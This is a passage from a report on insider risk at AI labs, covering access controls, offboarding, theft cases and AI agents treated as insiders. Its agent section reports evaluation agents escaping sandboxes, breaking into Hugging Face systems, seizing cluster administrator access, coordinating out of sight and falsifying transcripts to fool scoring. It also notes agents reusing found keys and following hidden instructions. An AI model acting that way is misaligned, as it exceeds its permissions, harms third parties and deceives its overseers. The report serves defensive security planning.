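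A rough calculation shows the benefit. Suppose each person with access has a chance *p* of turning against the lab in a given year. If *n* people can each copy the weights alone, the chance that at least one of them is willing to is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If the system requires two people, the lab is in danger only when at least two have turned:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹*

With an invented value of 0.5 percent for *p*, the results are:

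| People with access | One can act alone | Two must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.4% |

The last column overstates the risk because two dishonest colleagues would still have to find each other. But it also assumes that people become dishonest independently, which understates the risk, since a foreign service could recruit both. Even so, adding a second approver helps more in this example than removing 30 people, and doing both helps most.

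The calculation fails if the second person approves requests without reading them. A lab can test for this by submitting a few requests that a careful reviewer should refuse. RAND notes that systems with multiparty authorisation often have a separate route for emergency access, which organisations tend to neglect. If an engineer can declare an emergency and act alone, the catalogue needs an entry for that route.

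Time-limited access, often called "just-in-time" access, removes standing permissions. An engineer requests administrator rights for a particular task, and the system grants them for a few hours and records what the engineer does with them. An engineer who needs four hours a week holds the rights for 208 hours a year, against 8,760 for someone with permanent access. About 98 percent of the time, a stolen login gives the thief no administrator rights unless the thief can also get a request approved.

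The time limit protects much less against the engineer himself, because he can wait until he has a genuine task and copy the file then. Labs should therefore combine the two controls.

### The dispute over Anthropic's definition of an insider

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that labs keep accurate records of permissions, label sensitive information, look for unusual behaviour and train staff to hold one another accountable. It drew these practices from its members' published material and discussions with their security experts. The practices describe a shared baseline but don't show how well any one company follows it.

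Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities. In the May 2025 version, the ASL-3 security standard aimed to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. It covered "basic" insiders, who had no access to the systems that process weights. It excluded insiders whom a state had compromised and "sophisticated" insiders, who had persistent access to those systems or could request temporary access.

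An outside critic argued that Anthropic was breaking its policy's promise to stop corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and executives there could give an espionage team physical access to the machines. The critic took "insider" to mean an Anthropic employee or, at most, a contractor, so a cloud company's spies would count as a corporate espionage team.

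An Anthropic employee replied informally that "insider" could reasonably include people at partner companies. After further questions, the employee said they had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy referred to access to systems. On this view, a data-centre worker who could touch the machines but was not authorised to access the weights remained in scope. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such workers, but did not know every detail of the checks on partners. They promised to argue for clearer wording.

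The remaining disagreement was technical. A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon's Nitro system gives its operators no way to access customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps in those claims. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have often defeated hardware protections. RAND considers attacks on protected hardware difficult but within reach of skilled states.

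The critic's reading of the policy seems closer to the text, but the definition has a more general problem because it excluded anyone who *could request* temporary access. If a lab let more people request access, more people would fall outside the promise, and the lab could meet its standard more easily by becoming less secure. The critic thought the broad reading might exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would have expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access.

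Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, built around safety roadmaps and risk reports, so a catalogue that quotes the 2025 classes should give the version and date. In its own entries, a lab can avoid the dispute by listing each group separately instead of using "insider" as a category. Each entry can give the number of people in the group, what they can reach, and whether the current defences would stop them.

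### Vetting, monitoring and their costs

At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest limiting some insights to people cleared under a single country's system, such as cleared US persons, and not routinely sharing them with foreign staff. They note that this might require the government's help. A private company acting alone would also face legal trouble. US law generally forbids employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, and it restricts preferences for citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires them.

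Nationality is also a weak test. Montes was an American citizen with a clearance. So was Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, whom the study cites as an example of financial motives. A rule against hiring foreigners would not have kept either of them out. It would also exclude many of the researchers a frontier lab most wants to hire, and some of them would presumably go to a rival.

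Some governments can put pressure on staff through their family abroad, and this risk should not be ignored. The vulnerability is that one frightened person can copy the weights alone and has nobody safe to tell. Two-person authorisation and confidential support address this for every employee, whether or not they have family abroad. A lab can then reserve deeper checks for the few roles that need them and apply the same checks to everyone in those roles.

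Level 3 monitoring mostly covers the assets and flags changes from each account's normal activity, such as a sudden rise in downloads. Level 4 monitoring reaches into people's lives by combining building records, travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages. Data protection law in Europe requires an employer to show that such intrusion is necessary and proportionate.

False alarms make the problem worse. If a system wrongly flags 1 percent of 2,000 employees each month, the security team must investigate 20 innocent people. Staff who expect to be wrongly flagged may stop reporting their own mistakes. They may also stop raising safety concerns, especially if the lab has listed "conviction" as a motive and managers begin to treat dissent as a warning sign. Entries should therefore describe actions, such as an employee copying a file that their work doesn't require, rather than opinions.

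Vetting also creates a new asset to protect. The breach at the Office of Personnel Management affected tens of millions of records from the US security clearance application form, which asks about relatives, foreign contacts and debts. Those answers would help an intelligence service work out whom it could pressure. A lab that collects such details about its researchers should add the records to its catalogue, listing the threats to them and the few people who can open them.

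## Removing access when people leave or change roles

The old catalogues cover the risk from departing staff better than most of an AI lab's other risks. ISO's list of vulnerabilities includes "lack of formal procedure for user registration and de-registration" and "lack of formal process for access right review". A team can pair either one with the threat "abuse of rights" and add the asset to get an entry that works as well for a store of model weights as for a bank's customer records. NIST's 2002 row on former employees covers the same risk.

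The matching controls need little work either. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a large catalogue of security measures, has one control for people who leave (PS-4) and one for people who change jobs internally (PS-5). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to both.

| What NIST asks for | What an AI lab has to add |
|---|---|
| PS-4: disable access within a set time | The number of hours, and a list of every system that counts |
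| PS-4: revoke credentials | Keys that work without the company login |
| PS-4: hold an exit interview about security | Which of the person's projects are still secret |
| PS-4: recover company property | Checkpoints and datasets in personal folders |
| PS-4: keep access to information the leaver controlled | Encrypted files that only the leaver can open |
| PS-5: confirm which access the new job needs, and change the rest | An end date for helping the old team |

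NIST lets each organisation choose its own time limits, and RAND's 2026 study recommends only "timely" removal. A lab should set specific limits in writing so that it can tell when a removal is late. One hour for any access to weights and the same day for all other access would be reasonable.

### The procedure, from notice to the later check

**The notice period.** Someone who resigns usually keeps working for a few weeks. On the first day of that period, the security team should check the systems themselves and list everything the person can access, because a job description won't include tools that a colleague later gave them access to. The team can then remove any access the handover doesn't require. For example, a researcher who is spending two weeks on documentation doesn't need to read model weights. During this period, the team should also review the person's past file transfers and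 find new owners for anything that runs under their name.

Finding new owners is harder at an AI lab than at most companies. A training run can last for months and may use the login of whoever started it. If the IT department closes that account, the run may stop, so the research team asks to keep the account open until the run finishes, and then everyone forgets to close it. Long jobs should run under project accounts from the start. The lab should also find a new owner for any AI agents the leaver launched, or stop them.

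A dismissal has no notice period. According to NIST's guidance on PS-4, organisations sometimes disable an account before telling its owner. This is unpleasant, but someone who is told at 10 a.m. and keeps access until 5 p.m. has seven hours to copy files.

Access is easier to neglect when people change roles than when they leave, because nobody hands in a laptop and the old team often wants help for a while. Suppose an engineer starts with 25 access grants, then moves three times, gaining ten grants with each move and losing none. She now has 55, including some for projects she left years ago, and a thief who steals her login gets them all. At each move, the new manager should approve her whole list again, and anything she keeps for the old team should expire after, for example, 30 days. If the lab has divided its secrets into compartments, it also has to remove her from the old compartment's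 member list. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the lab to compare those member lists regularly with the actual settings in its login systems and on its doors.

Most companies use single sign-on, in which one company login opens many services. Closing that login is the most useful step on someone's last day, but it can leave a lot of other access open.

| What the leaver has | Does closing the company login end it? | What else to do |
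|---|---|---|
| Services behind single sign-on | It stops new logins, but an open session may continue | End all open sessions |
| API and SSH keys, which connect to services and servers without the company login | Often not | Delete each key wherever a system accepts it |
| Cloud service accounts, which are logins for software | No | Replace any keys the leaver could read |
| Shared secrets, such as a team password | No | Change them for the whole team |
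| Accounts with vendors | Only if the vendor uses the company login | Ask the vendor to close them |
| The right to approve other people's requests | Not always | Appoint a replacement, then remove the right |
| Badges | Not if the doors have their own system | Cancel the badge and collect it |
| Laptops, phones and hardware keys | Only in part; files stay on the device | Lock them remotely and collect them |
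| Local copies of weights, code or data | No | Search known storage; ask about personal accounts |
| Running jobs and agents | Not reliably | Check that each has a new owner or has stopped |

If a weight transfer needs two approvers and the lab removes one's approval rights before appointing a successor, the other cannot release anything alone, and colleagues will start using the emergency route.

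Shared secrets are the most awkward to revoke because everyone needs a new password when one person leaves, so teams put it off. The Frontier Model Forum advises labs to avoid static or persistent credentials, which would spare them much of this work. For example, a key that expires after 12 hours stops working even if the IT department doesn't know about it.

**The later check.** Two to four weeks after the removals, someone who did not carry them out should check the leaver's access again. By then a vendor may have restored an account from a backup, or a manager may have reopened one to get an old file. The BSI's older module *S 1.2 Personnel* also warns that when an employee leaves suddenly, the organisation may discover tampering with equipment, systems or data only much later. The check should therefore cover what the leaver changed in the last weeks, such as scheduled scripts and alarm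 settings, as well as what they can still open.

### Finding 45 open grants among 9,000

Suppose a large lab loses 360 people a year, counting contractors, and each has 25 access grants. The lab has to remove

*360 × 25 = 9,000 grants a year*

and if 99.5 percent of the removals succeed,

*9,000 × 0.005 = 45 grants stay live.*

If the failures are random, the 45 grants belong to about 42 different people, so more than one leaver in ten still has some access, even at a 99.5 percent rate that would satisfy most managers. Many of these grants will be harmless, such as a login to the canteen menu, but if one grant in 50 gives access to a store of model weights, roughly one of the 45 will.

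Without a later check, the lab accumulates 45 open grants a year and has 135 after three years. If the lab checks every three months and finds them all, each grant stays open for about six weeks on average, and five or six are open at any moment.

An auditor who tests a small sample will probably miss the problem. The chance that *n* randomly chosen removals include at least one failure is about

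*1 − 0.995ⁿ*

An auditor who samples 25 removals has a 12 percent chance of finding even one failure, and would need to sample nearly 600 to raise that chance to 95 percent. Sampling has a worse flaw if the auditor draws the cases from the IT department's tickets, because a grant of access that nobody knew about never had a ticket.

Comparing complete lists works much better:

1. Get the names and last days of all leavers from payroll, and those of contractors from the purchasing department or their agencies.
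2. Export the active accounts, keys and badges from every system, including those of cloud providers and vendors.
3. Match the two. Any leaver with an active account is a finding.
4. List the accounts and keys that have no named owner, and ask who uses them.
5. Search the logs for any use after the person's last day.

The fifth step shows the auditor whether the lab had a weakness or has already had an intruder. A computer can do most of the matching, so the auditor doesn't need to sample. Compiling the list of systems is harder, because the comparison can't include a tool the auditor doesn't know about. Invoices from software vendors will reveal some of these tools. The lab can also create a fictitious employee, give him 25 access grants, record his resignation, and check which grants still work a month later.

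Real failures probably won't be random. If 45 leavers all used the same internal tool and the checklist omits it, the lab gets the same 45 open grants. Adding the tool to the checklist would fix all of them, whereas asking the IT staff to be more careful would change nothing. An auditor should therefore sort the findings by system before blaming anyone.

### The Ding case

Even perfect offboarding would not have stopped the best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee, Linwei Ding. He joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where Google trains its models. The table is based on the prosecutors' account in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

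| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Ding uploads more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account |
| By 30 May 2023 | He founds Zhisuan, an AI company in China, without telling Google |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files to a second personal account while in China, and Google detects it |
| 8 December | He signs a statement that he has deleted all copies |
| 14 December | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |
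| 26 December | He resigns, giving 5 January as his last day |
| 29 December | Google learns that he has presented Zhisuan to investors, suspends his access and finds the earlier uploads |
| 4 January 2024 | Google collects his laptop and phone |

Google had many of the controls that a catalogue would recommend. It limited the files to staff whose work involved them, including Ding, logged transfers, and ran a system to catch data leaving its network. According to the prosecutors, Ding copied the files' contents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A colleague scanned his badge at the office on three days while he was in China, so the door records wrongly showed him at the office.

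The most useful detail for a catalogue is Google's delay in searching Ding's network history. By 8 December, Google had caught him uploading files and accepted his signed statement. He had told the investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. Google searched his network history and found the thousand files only on 29 December, after it heard about the investor event. It could have searched the same history on 8 December.

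The threat here is an authorised engineer who copies designs (ISO's "abuse of rights"), and the vulnerability is that the lab doesn't search the engineer's full transfer history after a first warning. The assets were designs for chips, networking hardware and the software that runs them, not model weights.

A catalogue that cites the Ding case should say that only his convictions for theft of trade secrets still stood when he was sentenced. In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August. In an order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the period in question, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge sentenced Ding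 on 1 September to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release.

The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding has appealed his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. For now, the case is evidence for an entry on insider theft but only weak evidence for one on recruitment by a state.

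### Copying in the last weeks

xAI's lawsuit against a former engineer, Xuechen Li, describes a faster version. In its complaint of August 2025, xAI alleges that Li copied confidential files about its Grok models from his work laptop to a personal system in late July, a few days before he resigned. He had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says that it discovered the copying in August, in a routine review of security logs. In September 2025, a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. These are an employer's claims in a civil suit, and a catalogue should label them that way.

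If the claims are right, the threat is again an authorised user who copies files, but the vulnerability differs from the one in Ding's case. A work laptop could send secret files to a private system, and the lab reviewed the logs too late to stop the transfer. Blocking such transfers, or checking a person's recent transfers on the day they resign, would address this vulnerability.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which collects cases of insider crime, reported in 2011 that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. They proposed that employers search their logs from that period whenever someone leaves. The finding covers only thieves who were caught, and people who copy everything in a hurry are presumably easier to catch than people who take a few files a week for a year.

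The thirty-day window before Ding's resignation covers the uploads of 2 December but misses the thousand earlier files, the last of which left Google nearly eight months before he resigned. He also downloaded stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The files were already in his private cloud account by then, so Google's logs would probably not have shown the download.

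A 30-day search takes little enough effort to run on everyone who leaves. For the few dozen people who can read weights or the most valuable insights, the lab should search as far back as its logs go, and it should run that search when one of them first breaks a rule on copying instead of waiting for a resignation. This requires keeping logs for longer than most thefts take, since a lab that deletes them after 90 days could not have reconstructed what Ding took.

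### RAND's new entry on former employees

RAND's 2024 study listed no attack vector for former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added one in 2026, which covers whatever these people still have in files, on paper or in memory. Former employees may pass it on for money, under threat, out of conviction or to help a new career, and some may not realise that what they know is secret.

This entry is broad, and the experts rated it feasible for every attacker class. That rating makes sense for an account that the lab forgot to close, but less for a researcher's memory, because an amateur with $1,000 could talk to her but might not understand what she told him.

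The study's example doesn't fit the vector very well either. The study describes an unnamed Chinese national who uploaded technical information from a large US technology company and left to found his own startup, citing the Justice Department's announcement of the Ding indictment. But prosecutors say Ding made the uploads while he worked at Google and founded Zhisuan almost seven months before he resigned. His case supports an entry on employees planning to leave.

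Under RAND's level 2 offboarding measure, the lab promptly removes all digital and physical access, recovers devices and storage media, gets confirmation that the person has returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and reminds the person of continuing duties under confidentiality agreements. The first two steps can be checked. Google obtained the confirmation about data from Ding on 8 December. It was worthless as proof of deletion, though a false signed statement may help a company in court later.

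Splitting the vector by what the person still has gives three entries that different people can fix.

| Asset | Threat | Vulnerability | Existing control, and where it fails | Further control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in cloud storage | A former contractor connects and copies them | His SSH key still works | IT closes the company login, but the storage accepts keys directly | Use keys that expire daily; compare active keys with the list of leavers |
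| Design documents for a training system | An engineer who plans to leave sends them to a private account | Nobody reviews small transfers over long periods | An alarm catches large uploads, but he sends a few pages at a time | Search the full transfer history at the first warning and at resignation |
| An unpublished training method | A former researcher explains it to a new employer | She doesn't know which parts are still secret | The exit interview mentions "confidential information" in general | Go through her projects one by one and say what she must not share |

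The IT department can close the first entry for good. The second needs someone to read logs, and the third can never close completely, because the lab can't check what a former employee says at a new workplace. That risk shrinks only with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years, depending on how soon the field moves on or someone else finds the same thing. The third entry should have a review date based on how long the insight is likely to remain useful, so that the lab stops guarding a method that everybody now uses.

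### Confidentiality agreements and the next job

A lab has to rely mostly on agreements to protect what departing staff know. Google's employment contract required Ding to keep its secrets, to keep no documents after leaving, and to take no outside work that conflicted with its business, but it didn't restrain him. Such contracts are more useful after a theft, because an employer who sues over a trade secret has to show that it took reasonable steps to protect it. RAND's 2026 study describes confidentiality agreements as a complement to technical controls, not a replacement for them.

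At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest giving each compartment a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, and having everyone with access sign an agreement that names the codeword. This gives an honest researcher more guidance than an agreement covering "all confidential information", and it avoids describing each secret in a document that would itself be worth stealing. At the exit interview, the lab can give the departing employee a list of codewords, and she will know exactly which projects it refers to.

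In many places, an employer can also forbid leavers to join a competitor for a time. California makes such non-compete clauses void in nearly all employment contracts, and many frontier labs are based there, so a researcher can leave one lab on Friday and start at its rival on Monday. She may use her general skills there but may not use or disclose trade secrets, and the line between the two is blurry. If her old lab spent six months on an approach that failed, and she advises the new one against trying it, she saves a competitor six months without copying a file or describing a method. Participants in RAND's workshop counted knowing what doesn't work as part of an insight.

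California's ban on non-compete agreements weakens security, but it also makes it easier for people to leave a lab whose conduct worries them. A lab can get some of the protection of a non-compete by moving people off the most secret work when they give notice, or by dividing that work so that few people know all of it.

### Keeping secrets without silencing warnings

Broad confidentiality agreements can stop people from reporting danger. In May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from exit agreements that had barred them from criticising the company, after reports that departing employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Such an agreement protects the company's reputation rather than secrets such as training methods, and it may keep a safety researcher from telling anyone about a dangerous model.

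RAND's level 2 benchmark lists whistleblower protection alongside the exit procedure. This protection is for staff who report *security* concerns, such as a colleague's abuse of access. Someone who thinks the lab is about to release an unsafe model has a different complaint, which may be about the lab's own managers.

US law gives some protection to employees who report dangers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Employers must mention this protection in their confidentiality agreements or lose the right to some damages. The act may not help when a model is dangerous but no law has been broken. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes further by forbidding developers of frontier models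 to use contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer in another role who discovers the same danger may not be protected.

The wording of the catalogue can reduce the conflict. The entry "A former employee discloses confidential information" covers both a researcher who sells a training recipe and one who warns a regulator, and a security team that reads it literally will try to prevent both. The entry should name the secret and the recipient, such as a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. The lab can then list the authorities a departing employee may still contact on the same page as the list of codewords, and have its lawyers confirm that nothing she signs on her last day contradicts that permission.

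## Adding entries for AI agents that hold credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task, such as opening files, running code or sending requests to other systems. Labs use their own agents to write software, run experiments and test new models. Much of this work requires a login, and the agent can read, change or pass on anything the login gives access to, including in ways nobody asked for. The published lists don't cover this. ISO's entries on accounts, for example, are written for a user who joins, works and leaves.

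### Asset, vulnerability or threat source

Suppose a lab has an agent that restarts failed training runs at night. It can log in to the cluster, read error messages and edit the training code. This one agent belongs in three places in the catalogue:

- **Asset.** The agent's login opens the cluster, so an intruder who steals it can copy checkpoints.
- **Vulnerability.** The agent reads error messages from outside software and may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in one. The stranger needs no login, because the agent has one.
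- **Threat source.** The agent's permissions don't let it restart a particular run, so it uses an engineer's key that it came across in a log. No attacker takes part.

The lab needs separate rows for theft of an agent's login and for hidden instructions in the text it reads, because the fixes differ. A login that expires every morning limits the theft but doesn't stop the agent from following hidden instructions. The vulnerability there is the agent's tendency to follow text from strangers, not the agent itself, so a row that lists only "AI agent" doesn't tell an engineer what to fix.

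### Treating an agent as an insider

In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) argue that organisations can adapt the methods they already use on staff to AI agents. Martin used to run the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways", and point out that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person".

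That definition covers only insiders who have gone wrong. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), an earlier version of the article, notes that the British authority for personnel security switched in 2023 to a much wider definition, which counts anyone who has or once had authorised access. The wider definition suits a catalogue better, since the team has to list its agents before it knows which will cause trouble.

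Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into measures before an organisation trusts someone, measures afterwards, and foundations such as governance. They suggest rough equivalents for AI.

| Practice for staff | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| CV | Model card, a document on a model's purpose and test results |
| Criminal record check | A shared register of past misbehaviour, which doesn't exist yet |
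| Psychological assessment | Tests of honesty and of resistance to manipulation |
| Software that flags unusual activity | The same kind of software, applied to the agent's account |
| Colleagues who report concerns | Models from other vendors that check the agent's output |

The evidence behind personnel security is weak, so a lab shouldn't assume that a practice works on AI agents just because companies have long used it on people.

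Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo to the US government from an organisation that tests models for deception, makes a similar argument. It says an insider risk arises when someone or something with authorised access does damage, intentionally or not. AI models have authorised access because they now run on classified military networks, and in experiments models have sabotaged work, lied about their actions and covertly gained extra access. Apollo Research concedes that such experiments don't show how a model will behave in normal use.

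The memo also notes that most American insider-threat policies refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes that follow them may leave AI out. A lab policy that covers "employees and contractors" has the same gap.

Apollo Research calls the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. This describes the damage fairly, because a leaked training method is just as lost whether a person or an agent leaked it. It is less accurate for the controls, because some work better on agents than on people and others don't work on agents at all.

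### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with tools for running code but no direct internet connection. The agents could also reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages and had a route to the internet.

From 8 July, agents got out through flaws in the package service. They then found login details that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had exposed online. By 13 July they had broken into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and nobody had told them to take any of these steps.

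METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. For the investigation, METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices. METR did not check OpenAI's account of its own response, so the claims about controls below rely on that account alone.

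A catalogue shouldn't cite the incident as a theft through a shared password, because OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the break-in. A team might still pick that credential as the missing control, since many research workloads had used it for the package service and agents had exploited it in June to gain administrator rights there.

Monitoring is a better candidate. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning and actions during many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that this software did not run on the evaluations in question, and that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The current version may be better than the one OpenAI had in July, since the company improved its monitoring with hindsight.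 Even so, an entry written in June could have read, "Nobody monitors what agents do during security evaluations." The package service's route to the internet needs its own row.

A catalogue that listed only OpenAI's own assets might have omitted the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not own the damaged systems. A lab whose agents could reach the outside world should also list other organisations' systems as assets.

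### Least privilege, monitoring and revocation

Least privilege means giving each user only the access that the task requires. It suits agents well because a lab can create an account for one task and delete it an hour later, which would be impractical for an employee. The usual mistake is to run the agent under its engineer's account. If the engineer has 55 access grants, an agent that needs one code repository gets all 55, and the logs show the engineer's name even when the agent acted.

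Agents can also accumulate access over time, as staff do. Martin and Mercer suggest that an agent might persuade a manager to extend its permissions by claiming that it can't do its work otherwise. An expiry date on every extension limits this accumulation.

In the July incident, the agents were able to post on the message board with only the minimal permissions for installing packages. A reviewer who looked at those permissions would probably have approved them, because the danger lay in what the package service could do. The catalogue should therefore record which services each agent can reach and what those services can reach in turn.

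A lab can monitor agents more thoroughly than people because it can record every command an agent runs, whereas recording everything an employee types would be too intrusive. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, though Martin and Mercer warn that this reasoning is not a literal account of how a model reached its answer.

A lab should also keep its logs where no agent can write to them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found small passages that the agents had falsified to mislead the automated scoring. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scoring and monitoring software reads.

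More than 70,000 messages in about five days, or over 13,000 a day, is too many for people to read. METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

Revoking an agent's access is simpler in principle than revoking an employee's, since an agent has no notice period and won't take what it knows to a competitor, but someone still has to decide to stop it. An internal team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to one of the evaluations, and the on-call responders told them they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can halt a run. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building tools to stop evaluations by agent type or task.

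Closing an agent's account doesn't undo what the agent has done. In June, agents at OpenAI created a lasting user account on the package service. A shutdown procedure should include a search for accounts, keys and scheduled jobs that the agent created.

### Motive, copies and the law

The motives ISO lists for insiders, such as money and revenge, don't fit an AI agent. Martin and Mercer trace an AI system's "intent" to its design, its instructions, or behaviour that emerges without either. The agents in July were pursuing their assigned tests by forbidden means, but the two investigations differ on their aim. OpenAI's emphasises the search for solutions, while METR's says the agents were probably mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

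For AI agents, a catalogue can replace the motive with the conditions that make trouble more likely, which a lab can change. One such condition was an impossible task. Of the 898 tests, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tests discussed on the message board. Another was that agents accepted instructions from other agents. The corresponding controls are to let an agent report that a task can't be done and to have it ignore instructions from unverified sources.

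Vetting also works differently for AI agents, because a test result applies to a model in a particular setup. When OpenAI later tested its models with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. Apollo Research similarly recommends testing models in the specific circumstances of their use.

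A bigger difference is that a lab that deploys a flawed model may have thousands of agents with the same flaw, whereas hiring a dishonest engineer adds only one dishonest person. Martin and Mercer wrote in 2025 that AI systems generally did not interact with one another, but that view has been out of date since the July incident, when some of the agents on the message board had identical tasks and formed teams with their duplicates.

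Copies weaken two-person authorisation if a lab uses agents as the approvers. Suppose an agent wrongly approves a harmful request with probability *p*, and *r* measures how strongly the errors of two agents are linked, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The chance that both approve is

*p² + r × p × (1 − p)*

If *p* is 1 percent, two independent approvers both fail in 0.01 percent of cases. If *r* is 0.5, both fail in about 0.5 percent of cases, 50 times as often. These values are invented. Copies also don't always act alike, since OpenAI found agents that declined to join the attack. But a second copy of the same model is a much weaker check than a person or an unrelated model.

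The law doesn't deter an agent either. An agent can't go to prison, lose its job or fear a lawsuit, so confidentiality agreements and acceptable-use policies don't restrain it. Martin and Mercer instead aim deterrence at outsiders who might try to manipulate an AI system. Inside the lab, a person has to be responsible, so every agent account needs a named owner.

### Coding assistants with more access than their users

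An AI system can also leak secrets while working as intended. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list leakage through coding assistants among their attack vectors. An assistant that can read most of a lab's code may include restricted material in its answer to someone who isn't authorized to see it. They describe the same risk in systems that automate research, and report that security staff at frontier AI companies are increasingly concerned.

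Suppose only six people are allowed to open the code for a new training method, but 1,500 employees use an assistant that searches every repository. An engineer outside the six asks how to make a training run more stable, and the assistant suggests the secret method. All 1,500 employees can now learn the method this way, although nobody has stolen anything and the engineer may not realise that the answer is restricted.

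ISO's entry "wrong allocation of access rights" would not help much here. A reviewer would find that the engineer correctly has no access to the repository and that somebody approved the assistant's access. The weakness appears only when the engineer searches the repository through the assistant. The assistant should search only what both it and the person asking may open.

That rule fails if the lab has trained the assistant on the restricted code, because the method may then be in the model's weights, where no permission check applies. The lab has to leave such code out of the training data or keep a separate assistant for the six people.

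### Three complete entries

The entries below are for an imaginary lab.

| Asset | Threat | Vulnerability | Existing control, and where it fails | Further control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on a research cluster | An agent with orders to repair a test script overwrites or copies them | The agent has its engineer's full permissions | The engineer approves the task, but nobody limits the access that comes with it | Give the agent its own login for the script alone; check which services it can reach |
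| Results of unpublished experiments | An intruder uses an old agent's key to read them | The agent's account has no named owner | Managers review their staff's accounts every quarter, but this one is on nobody's list | Require an owner and an end date for each account; suspend it when either lapses |
| An unpublished training method | An engineer from another team receives it in an assistant's answer | The assistant searches all code with its own permissions | The repository blocks the engineer, but not the assistant's answers | Apply the user's permissions to each search; plant harmless marker phrases in restricted code and ask for them from an ordinary account |

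The first entry can use ISO's "wrong allocation of access rights" as it stands. The second needs a rewritten version of ISO's entry on registering and de-registering users, because a review that starts from the payroll will never find an agent, including one left running after its owner has left. The third has no good counterpart in ISO's lists.

The second entry has the weakest evidence. OpenAI's shared credential shows how a lab can lose track of which agent did what, but the company doesn't report that an ownerless account caused the incident. But the entry is easy to test. The team can export every account that a program uses, ask who would respond to an overnight alarm about each one, and suspend any account for which nobody can name a person.

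## Scoring the pairs and choosing controls

A lab with 60 pairs for a single asset can't fix them all in the same month, so it has to decide which to fix first. The usual method is to score each pair for likelihood and consequence, combine the two scores, and start with the highest result. ISO/IEC allows likelihood to be a word such as "rare", a probability, or a frequency over a period, and the team can measure it or judge it. Consequences can also be words or numbers. The standard defines the level of risk as a combination of consequences and likelihood, but the definition doesn't specify how to combine them. The contents list from Standards Australia shows that the annex covers both a qualitative and a quantitative approach.

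### Three pairs on a scale from 1 to 5

A common choice is to score both from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The pairs below come from the earlier lists, and the scores are invented for an imaginary lab.

| Pair | Likelihood | Consequence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies a late checkpoint that nobody deleted | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| A coding assistant reveals a restricted method to other staff | 4 | 3 | 12 |
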